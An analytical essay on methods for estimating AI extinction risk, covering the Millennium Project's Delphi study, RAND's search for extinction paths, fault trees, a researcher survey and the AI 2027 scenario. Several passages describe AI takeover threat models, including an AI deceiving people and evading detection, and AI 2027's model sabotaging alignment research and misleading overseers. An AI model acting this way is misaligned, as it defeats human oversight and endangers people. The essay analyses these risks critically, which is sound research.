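A steering committee began the Millennium Project's study by writing 22 questions, ranging from how AGI might arise to whether it should have rights. The committee chose 55 people from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Project has since described this stage as interviews with 55 thinkers, but according to its *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), some people gave interviews, some wrote replies, and the researchers collected the views of others from online statements. Altman's came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. Participants answered only the questions they wanted to. One reply about preventing an arms race is from ChatGPT, which is not among the 55.

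The study defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously to solve novel and complex problems about as well as people or better. A system that did most of the world's paid work but could not edit its code would not count. The study defines superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues its own goals without their understanding or control. Because this definition includes loss of control, it leaves open whether AGI will become a superintelligence, but not whether people could control one.

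Extinction comes up mainly in answers to the second question, about the most serious outcomes if the world governs AGI badly or not at all. Russell replied that if the systems were badly designed, people would lose the power to decide what happens and everything would be uncertain, "including human survival." The physicist Max Tegmark warned that humans might go extinct unless researchers get more time to solve alignment. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, thought a government takeover of all AI for military purposes could end the species. He also thought AI would probably turn out better with no formal government control than with heavy control. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought the biggest danger was incompetent AI making bad decisions, and he proposed making AI smarter.

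These replies describe what could follow from bad governance. A forecast would also require estimates of how likely bad governance is and how likely it is to lead to extinction. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from a failure to control AI, but he was reporting their estimates, not his own. The interviews are better evidence of which dangers well-known figures had in mind in 2023 and how much their proposed remedies conflict.

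### What the Delphi panel rated

The Project recruited the second panel through its local groups and other contacts, seeking politicians, diplomats, lawyers, futurists and ethicists as well as AI experts. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. Of the panel, 39% came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. These percentages are consistent with a total of 306 people, which is more than the 229 who answered, so they seem to describe those who signed in. Of the participants who gave their gender, 76% were men.

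Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing nonmilitary AGI on a scale that went up to 10. The Project reported the share who gave each one a 9 or a 10:

| Proposed requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| A UN agency can address and deter AGI arms races | 66% |
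| An AGI respects Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% |
| Developers comply with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| Countries license AGI | 39% |
| Software inside every AGI audits it continuously | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 28% |

More than twice as many people gave top marks to Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as to the lessons of arms-control treaties. One participant objected that Asimov himself repeatedly showed how his laws contradict one another. Counting only top marks also hides moderate support, because a score of 8 is treated the same as a score of 1.

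The panel then judged how effective five models of global governance would be. The percentages here come from the published counts:

| Model | Ratings | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups that uses narrow AI to monitor AGI | 179 | 50% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing agencies | 184 | 46% | 24% |
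| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few centers under international supervision | 180 | 42% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 41% | 26% |

The Project reports 51% for the first model, apparently because it added two rounded percentages, but the count was 90 out of 179, or 50.3%. The results for a UN agency and for a network that nobody owns were about a percentage point apart, though the two ideas are nearly opposite.

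The format put little, if any, pressure on participants to agree. One comment called the UN the only feasible place for global governance of AI, and another said it was not trustworthy. Agreement is clearer in the Project's summary than in the ratings. The summary says most participants recognized the "common existential threat of unregulated AGI," but none of the 12 survey questions asked about such a threat.

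### A recommendation older than the survey

Jerome Glenn, the Project's chief executive, had argued for a treaty before the study began. Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* argues that the initial conditions of AGI, such as its values, off-switches and audits, will determine whether a later superintelligence benefits humanity, so governments need an agreement on those conditions and a body to enforce it. Creating both may take ten or twenty years or more, and some experts expect AGI within that time, so the paper argues that the work has to start right away.

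The first step is the weakest because Glenn expects AGI to rewrite its own code continually, and a system that does so may not keep the conditions it started with. He therefore wants audits to run continuously instead of once a year like a financial audit. Only 29% of the Delphi panel gave the top rating to auditing software inside every AGI, although 44% gave it to continuous audits under national licensing.

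By August 2023, three months before the Delphi opened, Glenn was publicly calling for a UN convention on AGI and a UN agency to enforce it, as the University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* reported. Several survey questions were then worded as if the agency would exist, and asked what its design should include. Participants who opposed the agency could give low ratings or object in a comment, but a high rating for a feature such as an off-switch did not show that a participant wanted the UN to run it.

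The ratings also had little effect on which proposals the Project recommended. Its summary of recommendations includes the auditing software and the lessons from weapons treaties, two of the lowest-rated items. The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governing AGI* (2024) then recommended a US licensing system, with government simulations to test an AGI's safety before licensing, and a UN convention with separate sections for narrow AI and AGI. The survey did not establish the case for these proposals, though there may be good arguments for them. In the survey, 39% of the panel gave national licensing the top rating, and fewer than half thought the main UN agency model would be highly effective.

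Glenn has since taken the proposal further. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, asked him to form and chair an expert panel on AGI, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Its members included Russell, who had taken part in both earlier stages of the study. According to The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026), Glenn argued in an interview recorded in July 2026 that signs of emerging superintelligence already exist and that the time for preventive action may be running out. Under the study's definition of superintelligence, these would be signs of AI escaping human control.

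### Scenarios for 2035

For the third stage, The Millennium Project (2024) announced five scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035, ranging "from failure to success," by Glenn, Goertzel, the Bulgarian researcher Mariana Todorova, and the futurists David Wood and José Cordeiro. The scenarios appeared on August 15, 2026, in a 169-page report that also covers the first two stages. In its announcement, The Millennium Project (2026) warns that AI could leave humanity behind "as the Neanderthals were left behind," which is a mild way of describing extinction, since the Neanderthals died out. A scenario that stops in 2035 can show governance failing without showing whether anyone survives.

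Glenn's earlier paper contains three shorter sketches, which show what he thinks decides the outcome:

- In the first, AGI develops alongside humanity. Governments agree on good initial conditions in time, and a UN agency can have Interpol freeze any AGI that fails an audit or has no license. The agency also uses an AGI of its own, since only an AGI can keep up with the others. Extinction does not occur.
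- In the second, people merge with AI through brain implants. The outcome depends on whether enough people do so for humans and machines to develop together before superintelligence arrives. Extinction does not occur here either.
- In the third, countries, companies and criminals race to build different AGIs, and a hurried treaty has no powers of enforcement. A superintelligence emerges unnoticed from the interactions among these systems, and "nightmares of science fiction" follow. Glenn does not say whether they include extinction.

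Glenn stated the same choice as a conditional in Imagining the Digital Future's *Essays Part II*. If licensing and global governance work before anyone releases AGI on the internet, he expects an economy in which people are free to develop themselves. Goertzel told the Project that who owns AGI and what it does will matter more than regulation. The two therefore disagree about what a scenario should vary, and a set of scenarios written by either one alone might have looked quite different.

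*Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (Wood, 2024) presents four AGI scenarios. Wood hoped that all but one would be "self-blocking prophecies," meaning warnings that prevent what they describe. If such a warning works, the events it describes will not happen, so accuracy is a poor test of it.

### Effectiveness is not danger

A rating of a policy's effectiveness can't be used as an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose two participants both rate a UN agency as highly effective, meaning that it would halve the risk of extinction. If one thinks the risk without an agency is 20% and the other thinks it is 0.2%, the agency removes ten percentage points of risk for the first and a tenth of a point for the second. Low ratings are just as ambiguous, because participants can have nearly opposite reasons for them. One participant saw a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years, after which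 humans could not control AI, and so had reason to rate a UN agency poorly. Another had reason to do the same because they trusted private competition more than public regulation.

The comments show that participants also used the scale in different ways. One person liked the idea of UN governance software but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Someone doubted that AGI could learn the difference between how people act and how they should act, yet gave that a 7 as something to strive for. The same person gave monitoring for signs of superintelligence a 10, partly in the hope that a high score would get people talking about it. When asked how effective a decentralized AGI would be, several participants instead predicted that it would happen anyway. Forecasting tournaments discourage tactical answers by scoring them against events, but nobody can score ratings of a nonexistent agency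 this way.

### The case for breadth

The Project justifies its broad panel on political grounds, arguing that AGI governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states design it. A defender could add that diplomats would not learn which rules other countries might accept, or how a rule could go wrong, from a single number produced by a few good forecasters.

The comments lend some support to this reply, because they include points that a probability of extinction would not have captured. Most participants gave an off-switch the highest rating, but a few pointed out that shutting down an AGI could do harm if hospitals depended on it, and that an attacker might trigger the switch. One suggested shutting down individual modules instead. Another noted that inspectors had struggled to enforce bans on land mines and chemical weapons, even though they can physically examine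 them. In the first stage, an anonymous former OECD official asked what the world should do if researchers find that nobody can guarantee a safe superintelligence. The official thought a pause of 10 to 20 years might be necessary, perhaps followed by the removal of most computers, and that hardly anyone had planned for this.

The panel's breadth is still a weaker defense than it would be if the panel were representative. Participants came through the Project's own network, and the list of them includes Glenn and his co-founder, Theodore Gordon. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population but supplied 3% of the panel. The Project's later publicity also overstates the survey's size. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes a survey of 335 people, which is close to the number who signed in, but about a third of the people who signed in never answered a question.

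The Project has since opened another real-time Delphi, on how AGI could strengthen social cohesion by 2035. In Wood's *AGI and Social Coherence* (2026), Bruce Lloyd, a longtime supporter of the Project, asks whether the best AI systems should also take part, and offers slides based on ten models' answers. Including these models would perhaps add little breadth, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

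## Testing whether a path to extinction is possible

The Millennium Project asked people how the world should govern AGI. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, three RAND researchers looked for chains of events through which AGI could kill every human. They did not count paths that led only to the collapse of society.

### RAND's three cases

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, gave the reasoning in Scientific American: humans are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. One sound counterexample would refute the hypothesis, but failed attempts could never prove it, because the next scenario might succeed.

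The researchers examined three dangers that people often call existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions on each, which come to this:

| Case | What would have to be true | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | AI brings about the use of nuclear weapons, and the war leaves no survivors | No plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints |
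| Pandemic | AI causes an extremely lethal pandemic, then reaches the isolated communities that survive it | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but the team can't rule it out |
| Climate manipulation | Someone secretly makes enough powerful greenhouse gas to leave nowhere habitable | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The nuclear conclusion rests on one argument about AI's access to the weapons and another about the number of weapons. The team considered whether AI could gain access by being given a role in launch decisions by a government, by deceiving the people who make those decisions, or by taking control without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND found that AI could not cause nuclear use "at present" because of strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments built AI into the decision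 chain. Vermeer writes that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild. This second argument is stronger because it applies however AI gains access, including in ways the team did not imagine.

Other experts rate nuclear war differently. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reported that in October 2026 a Lancet commission on global threats to health said both nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI had "extinction potential" this century, although an accompanying editorial called the likelihood of both low. The commission pointed to a famine that would affect every region of the world. Such a famine could still leave survivors in every region, so this point alone does not refute RAND's conclusion.

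The pandemic case shows how hard it would be to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, which is 160 times the tournament's threshold. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to keep working after the people who run its power stations and data centers had died. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a "plausible extinction threat," which sounds firmer than the report's wording but doesn't mean that a pandemic is likely to cause extinction.

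Climate manipulation came closest to refuting the hypothesis, and the report calls it a "potential falsification." The team thought people could survive faster ordinary climate change by moving, toward the poles if necessary, but might have nowhere to go if someone deliberately released far more potent gases. However, the hypothesis was about AI, and this scenario had the weakest connection to it, because the researchers could not see why a group intent on releasing such gases would need AI's help.

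From the three cases, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these four would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception.

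The objective is the most debatable requirement. RAND's researchers hold that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* explains that many alignment researchers worry less about an AI that wants people dead than about one that treats them as an obstacle to some other goal. An AI that set out to remove that obstacle would still meet RAND's requirement, since it would be aiming at extinction as a means. An AI that used up the land and energy people need, without aiming at extinction, would not meet it, and none of RAND's three scenarios resembles that case.

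The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND's study focused on extinction that happens quickly. The Observatory argues that once people have lost control to AI, they will probably never regain it, so the AI could take as long as it liked and use any mixture of methods. RAND partly concedes this, saying that a capable adversary might combine several methods and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. But the Observatory's argument assumes a lasting loss of control, so it still has to be shown that AI could take control in the first place.

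### What "cannot rule out" means

A path to extinction that researchers can't rule out may still be impossible. Their inability to rule it out reflects what they know, and sets no minimum on its probability. If the RAND team had known less about pandemics, it would also have been unable to rule them out, but the risk would have been the same. Even a path that is proven possible leads to extinction only if an AI or a person takes it and everyone else fails to stop them.

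The reverse mistake is to treat a failed search as proof of safety. A failed search is stronger evidence of safety when the searchers were more likely to find a path if one existed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that a workable path exists. If the search would find an existing path 60% of the time, failure lowers the chance to (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. If the search would find it 95% of the time, failure lowers the chance to about 5%. Three people who examined three familiar dangers would have little basis for claiming a 95% chance of finding methods that a superintelligence might invent.

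The 1942 calculation about igniting the atmosphere was more reassuring because it set a physical limit instead of checking possible bomb designs one at a time. RAND's argument from the number of warheads is somewhat similar, but the team had no such limit for pandemics.

Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone. He opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. Instead, he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. Most of these steps would reduce the danger whether or not an AI was behind it.

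### Fault trees

RAND's four requirements have a simple logical structure, because an AI needs all of them. Most dangers are more complicated, with several routes to the same result, each with several requirements. A fault tree diagrams this structure, starting at the top with the outcome to avoid and working down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, while an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

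*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees. The study also used event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one family of scenarios, in which people build a "seed AI" that improves itself until it can dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to occur. The AI gains control only if such a takeoff is physically possible, someone builds the seed AI, and containment fails. It then causes a catastrophe only if human attempts to make its goals safe fail, it does not make its own goals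 safe, and nothing deters it.

Below these conditions the tree divides further. A seed AI could have a new design or could copy a whole human brain, and copying a brain takes three steps. With invented probabilities, that part of the tree might look like this:

- **Someone builds a seed AI (OR): 28%**
  - A new design works: 20%
  - Brain emulation works (AND): 10%
    - Scanning a brain in enough detail: 50%
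    - Translating the scan into a digital model: 40%
    - Running the model: 50%

If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, so the probability of brain emulation is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. An OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each event does not happen and subtracts the result from 1, so the probability of a seed AI is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The tree also shows where to intervene. A ban on detailed brain scans would close the emulation route but lower the chance of a seed AI only from 28% to 20%.

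Choosing the wrong logic gate ("and" or "or") in a fault tree can matter more than getting a probability wrong. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next, they write that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. If each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and". The second sentence fits their definition of containment better, since a superintelligence that people still contain has not taken over.

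Barrett and Baum say that they do not know which gate is right for safe goals. They list four kinds of safeguard that developers could build in before the takeoff: goals that will turn out to be safe, goals that will stay the same, openness to correction, and anything else. One working safeguard may be enough, in which case the AI becomes dangerous only if all four fail. Or the AI may need all four, because a safe goal is useless if it later changes. They draw a gate labeled "AND/OR?" to record the doubt. If each safeguard has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that the AI becomes dangerous is 0.8% if one safeguard is enough and 76% if all four are needed. Two analysts could agree on every safeguard's chance of failing and still differ almost a hundredfold in their results, so some disagreements that seem to be about probability may actually be about the structure of the tree.

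Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of the tree because too many were highly uncertain, though the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later multiplied his own estimates along a comparable chain. Anyone who fills in the tree also has to decide how its parts depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Barrett and Baum's six main conditions form 15 pairs, and some of the conditions are plainly connected. For example, a very fast takeoff would leave people little time to contain the AI or correct its goals.

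The top of their tree is a "major global catastrophe," which includes extinction but has no exact boundary. They also assume, for the analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not catastrophic in itself, so their model would not count a peaceful but permanent takeover as a catastrophe.

### Asking researchers which path they expect

RAND's cases concern the means of killing, but a complete path also needs a cause, such as a war or an AI with the wrong goals. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 researchers in August 2020 which causes they thought most likely. Most of the researchers worked at AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, had caused it.

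| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world and leaves very little of what people value |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all influence |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
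| War | AI makes a war between humans worse, and people's own actions cause the catastrophe |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers varied widely, even though these medians seem to suggest that the group had no favorite. Almost all respondents (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70% or more.

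For example, suppose three researchers divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. Every scenario then has a mean of 33% and a median of 10%, even though each researcher considers one scenario much more likely than the others. The medians also total only 30%, so they can't serve as a set of probabilities. The survey's medians have the same problem because they total at most 82.5%.

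The disagreement still fell well short of complete polarization. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found mean absolute deviations (the average distance between the answers and their mean) of 9 to 18 percentage points. If the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, the deviation would have been about 28 points. The respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

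Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. The researchers suggest that some may have come to expect a different disaster to happen first. The median respondent still gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes influence from people.

None of these numbers measures how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose one respondent thinks an AI catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening and another thinks 1%, and both put a 10% chance on misuse being the cause if one happens. The overall chance of a catastrophe through misuse is then 3% for the first respondent and 0.1% for the second. Their answers look identical because the survey covered only scenarios in which a catastrophe had already happened.

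Another problem was the definition, which counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 if a well-designed AGI would have prevented it but nobody had built one. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so, and one respondent remembered being unsure about this. The scenarios also overlapped. The researchers advised readers to treat the results only as an indication of which scenarios people find most plausible.

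Most respondents had already decided to work on the risks of AI, so their answers do not represent the views of AI researchers in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes of earlier surveys that people who think the whole subject is silly may not return a questionnaire.

### Paths that nobody has listed

The option with the highest median in the survey, "other scenarios," does not specify a path. Some respondents described what they had in mind. Most of their ideas had no public write-up, although a few were variations on scenarios already on the list. Barrett and Baum's tree has the same problem, because its branches for "other seed AI," "other novel design" and "other failure" make it nominally complete but give an analyst nothing specific to examine.

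Engineers can usually list in advance how a reactor might fail because they know its parts and purpose, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of AI systems that have general abilities and work in open-ended surroundings. RAND's own staff had worried about dangers outside the three cases. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux described a slow-moving catastrophe in which AI weakens institutions and makes it harder to respond to pandemics or climate change. Jonathan Welburn feared that concentrated wealth and power would make the whole system collapse, though he expected the collapse to last generations rather than forever. Neither path ends in extinction by itself, but a weakened society might not survive a later shock.

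Leaving something out can bias an estimate in either direction. Analysts who add up the probabilities of different routes to extinction will get too low a total if they forget a route, while those who multiply the probabilities of the conditions a single route requires will get too high a result if they forget a condition. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, instead lists ways for humanity to survive. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Each survival story describes a way for one of the premises to be false. An analyst who uses this list but overlooks a way to survive will overestimate the danger.

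Analysts do not need to list every path if they can find something that every path requires. RAND's four capabilities are an attempt to do this. If they are necessary, keeping AI dependent on human maintainers would block even unknown methods. But the team derived them from only three cases. Analysts can also search for paths more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that goes through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, tracing forward from each to possible harms and backward from the harms. This should catch more than a brainstorm would, but only within the categories that someone thought to include.

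The incompleteness of a list of extinction scenarios is also weak evidence of danger. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a new technology, and most technologies have not come close to killing everyone. The objection that such lists are incomplete is a good reason not to be reassured by a short one, but a high estimate of extinction risk needs other support.

### Paths too vague to test

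Other critics complain that the paths are not specific enough. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, admitted that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," the Los Angeles Times reported. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the arguments as science fiction that helps the laboratories recruit. According to Business Today, a contributor to an MIT Technology Review analysis argued that no realistic path leads from present AI capabilities to everyone's death. That may well be right about present systems, but most of those giving the warnings are worried about future ones.

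A common reply is that a prediction can be sound without the details. A beginner, for example, can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to name the winning moves. The example supports this general point better than it supports a prediction of extinction, because chess has fixed rules and grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners. There is no such record for superintelligence, and greater intelligence may not overcome every physical obstacle, such as the dispersal of people across the planet.

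The research group AI Impacts separates arguments for particular scenarios from general evidence that doesn't specify a scenario, such as surveys in which experts give extinction a non-negligible chance. General evidence could justify concern even if every published scenario were wrong. But if the experts based their answers on those scenarios, treating the survey as separate evidence would count the scenarios twice.

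Davila Montenegro's proposal to test components applies even to a path whose ending is vague. Researchers can measure whether AI systems deceive their supervisors, how much physical equipment they control and how long they could run without human help. If AI systems persistently failed to do any one of these things, that would be evidence against every path of the kind RAND described. Success at all three would make a disaster easier to bring about, but it would not show that one was coming.

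Adding detail to a path makes it easier to criticize but also less probable, since every added step must also come true. Some writers accept the lower probability. *AI 2027*, a narrative from 2025, gives dates for its steps, so readers can at least compare the early ones with actual events.

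## Dated narratives and role-play exercises

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a dated narrative, which follows one course of events in detail. It runs month by month from mid-2025 until AI either kills everyone or leaves a small group of people in charge of the world. In a role-play exercise, participants play governments and companies, and their decisions produce the course of events. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 such exercises.

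### Writing the story

The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs and American export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast chip supplies and security. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had replied to Pinker, rewrote their text to make it more engaging. The team knew AI laboratories well, but the fatal part of the story depends on biology and manufacturing, and none of the five lists a background in either field.

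The AI Futures Project team wrote its scenario one period at a time, from the first period, up to mid-2025, through to an ending. The team then scrapped the draft and started over. More than 100 people commented on the text. The number of role-play exercises that informed the scenario is less certain. AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives only "more than a dozen", though the team has run its own exercise over 30 times in all.

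The team also published forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, the date of superhuman coding and the speed of progress after it. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the story was only partly based on these forecasts. The computing forecast came early and went straight into the text. For the AI's goals, the authors listed several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely. But they finished the timing models late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so these models are mostly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. An error in them therefore weakens the case for the dates but doesn't show that the authors would have written a different story.

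### From stolen weights to extinction

The story concerns OpenBrain, a fictional American company several months ahead of its rivals. In early 2026 its AI systems let it improve algorithms 50% faster than its researchers could alone. A year later China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, the numbers needed to run a copy. OpenBrain then automates coding, which makes its algorithmic progress four times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. By the end of 2027 its systems are superintelligent and progress is 2,000 times as fast.

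Training rewards the model Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest. It develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, with almost no concern for people, and it quietly sabotages research that could expose it. OpenBrain's staff notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that the noise is disrupting sabotage. In October 2027 someone leaks a memo they wrote to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China is only two months behind.

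In the race ending, they carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. By the end of 2028, the factories it directs are making a million robots a month. The next year, the United States and China replace their AIs with a joint system, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both countries but is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains for possible revival, so according to a footnote, "arguably" only a few people died. This would still be an extinction under the tournament's definition, which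 is based on how many people are alive.

This ending meets all four of RAND's requirements. Consensus-1 builds its robots before it attacks, so it can reach isolated survivors and run its machines without people. But this requires another demanding assumption, that a robot economy can grow from very little to self-sufficiency in about two years.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. It eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which uses its power fairly well. China's AI is still misaligned, and the American one gives it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. Rodriguez and Cox summarize this ending as an irreversible concentration of power and the other as extinction.

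### How likely the authors thought it was

The authors called the scenario their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, whereas the Centre for Future Generations had declined to say how likely its scenarios were. Lifland said they tried to choose the most likely course on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. They therefore did not mean that events would probably follow the whole text. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

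The year in the title of *AI 2027* was easy to misread. According to AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, the story shows "something like our mode," the single most likely year, while the authors' medians were later. A forecaster could give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, and still think it will more likely than not arrive after 2030. The authors were also much less certain about everything after 2026, because from then on AI would be speeding up its own development. They thought progress from automating most of an engineer's job to surpassing people at every task could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the story.

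Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have produced a typical future either. Lifland gave the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the likelier outcome every month will always leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thought that the scenario, if anything, included too few strange events, although critics could have pointed to each one as improbable.

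Extinction is less certain than the takeover that precedes it. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He reasoned that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing people, since it could move them somewhere like Antarctica, and that even slight concern for them might be enough. A reader who accepts everything up to the takeover should therefore, on the authors' own view, put the chance of extinction at roughly 50%.

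The extinction date of 2030 has even less support. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked why a superintelligence would wait more than two years to attack. Lifland answered that it had little to lose by waiting until it was sure it could survive without humans, but that he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact timing. In their view, people had already lost control by the end of 2027. Forecasters therefore can't treat 2030 as a modeled estimate of the year of extinction.

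Lifland said that he and his co-authors wrote a second ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a version in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but could not find a realistic way for governments to allow the time.

### How the dates moved

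The timing model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, defined as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033. Each forecast had a wide range. Lifland's 80% interval, for example, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

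The team later replaced this milestone with a slightly easier one, the automated coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The change makes some of the forecasts harder to compare:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
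| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated coder in 2032, AGI in about 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |

The dates moved later and then earlier again. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), a Romanian account of a Guardian article, reported only the first move. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the second, three months after the team had published a new model. A summer update moved the dates slightly earlier still, partly because progress had been running at about 75% of the story's pace, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

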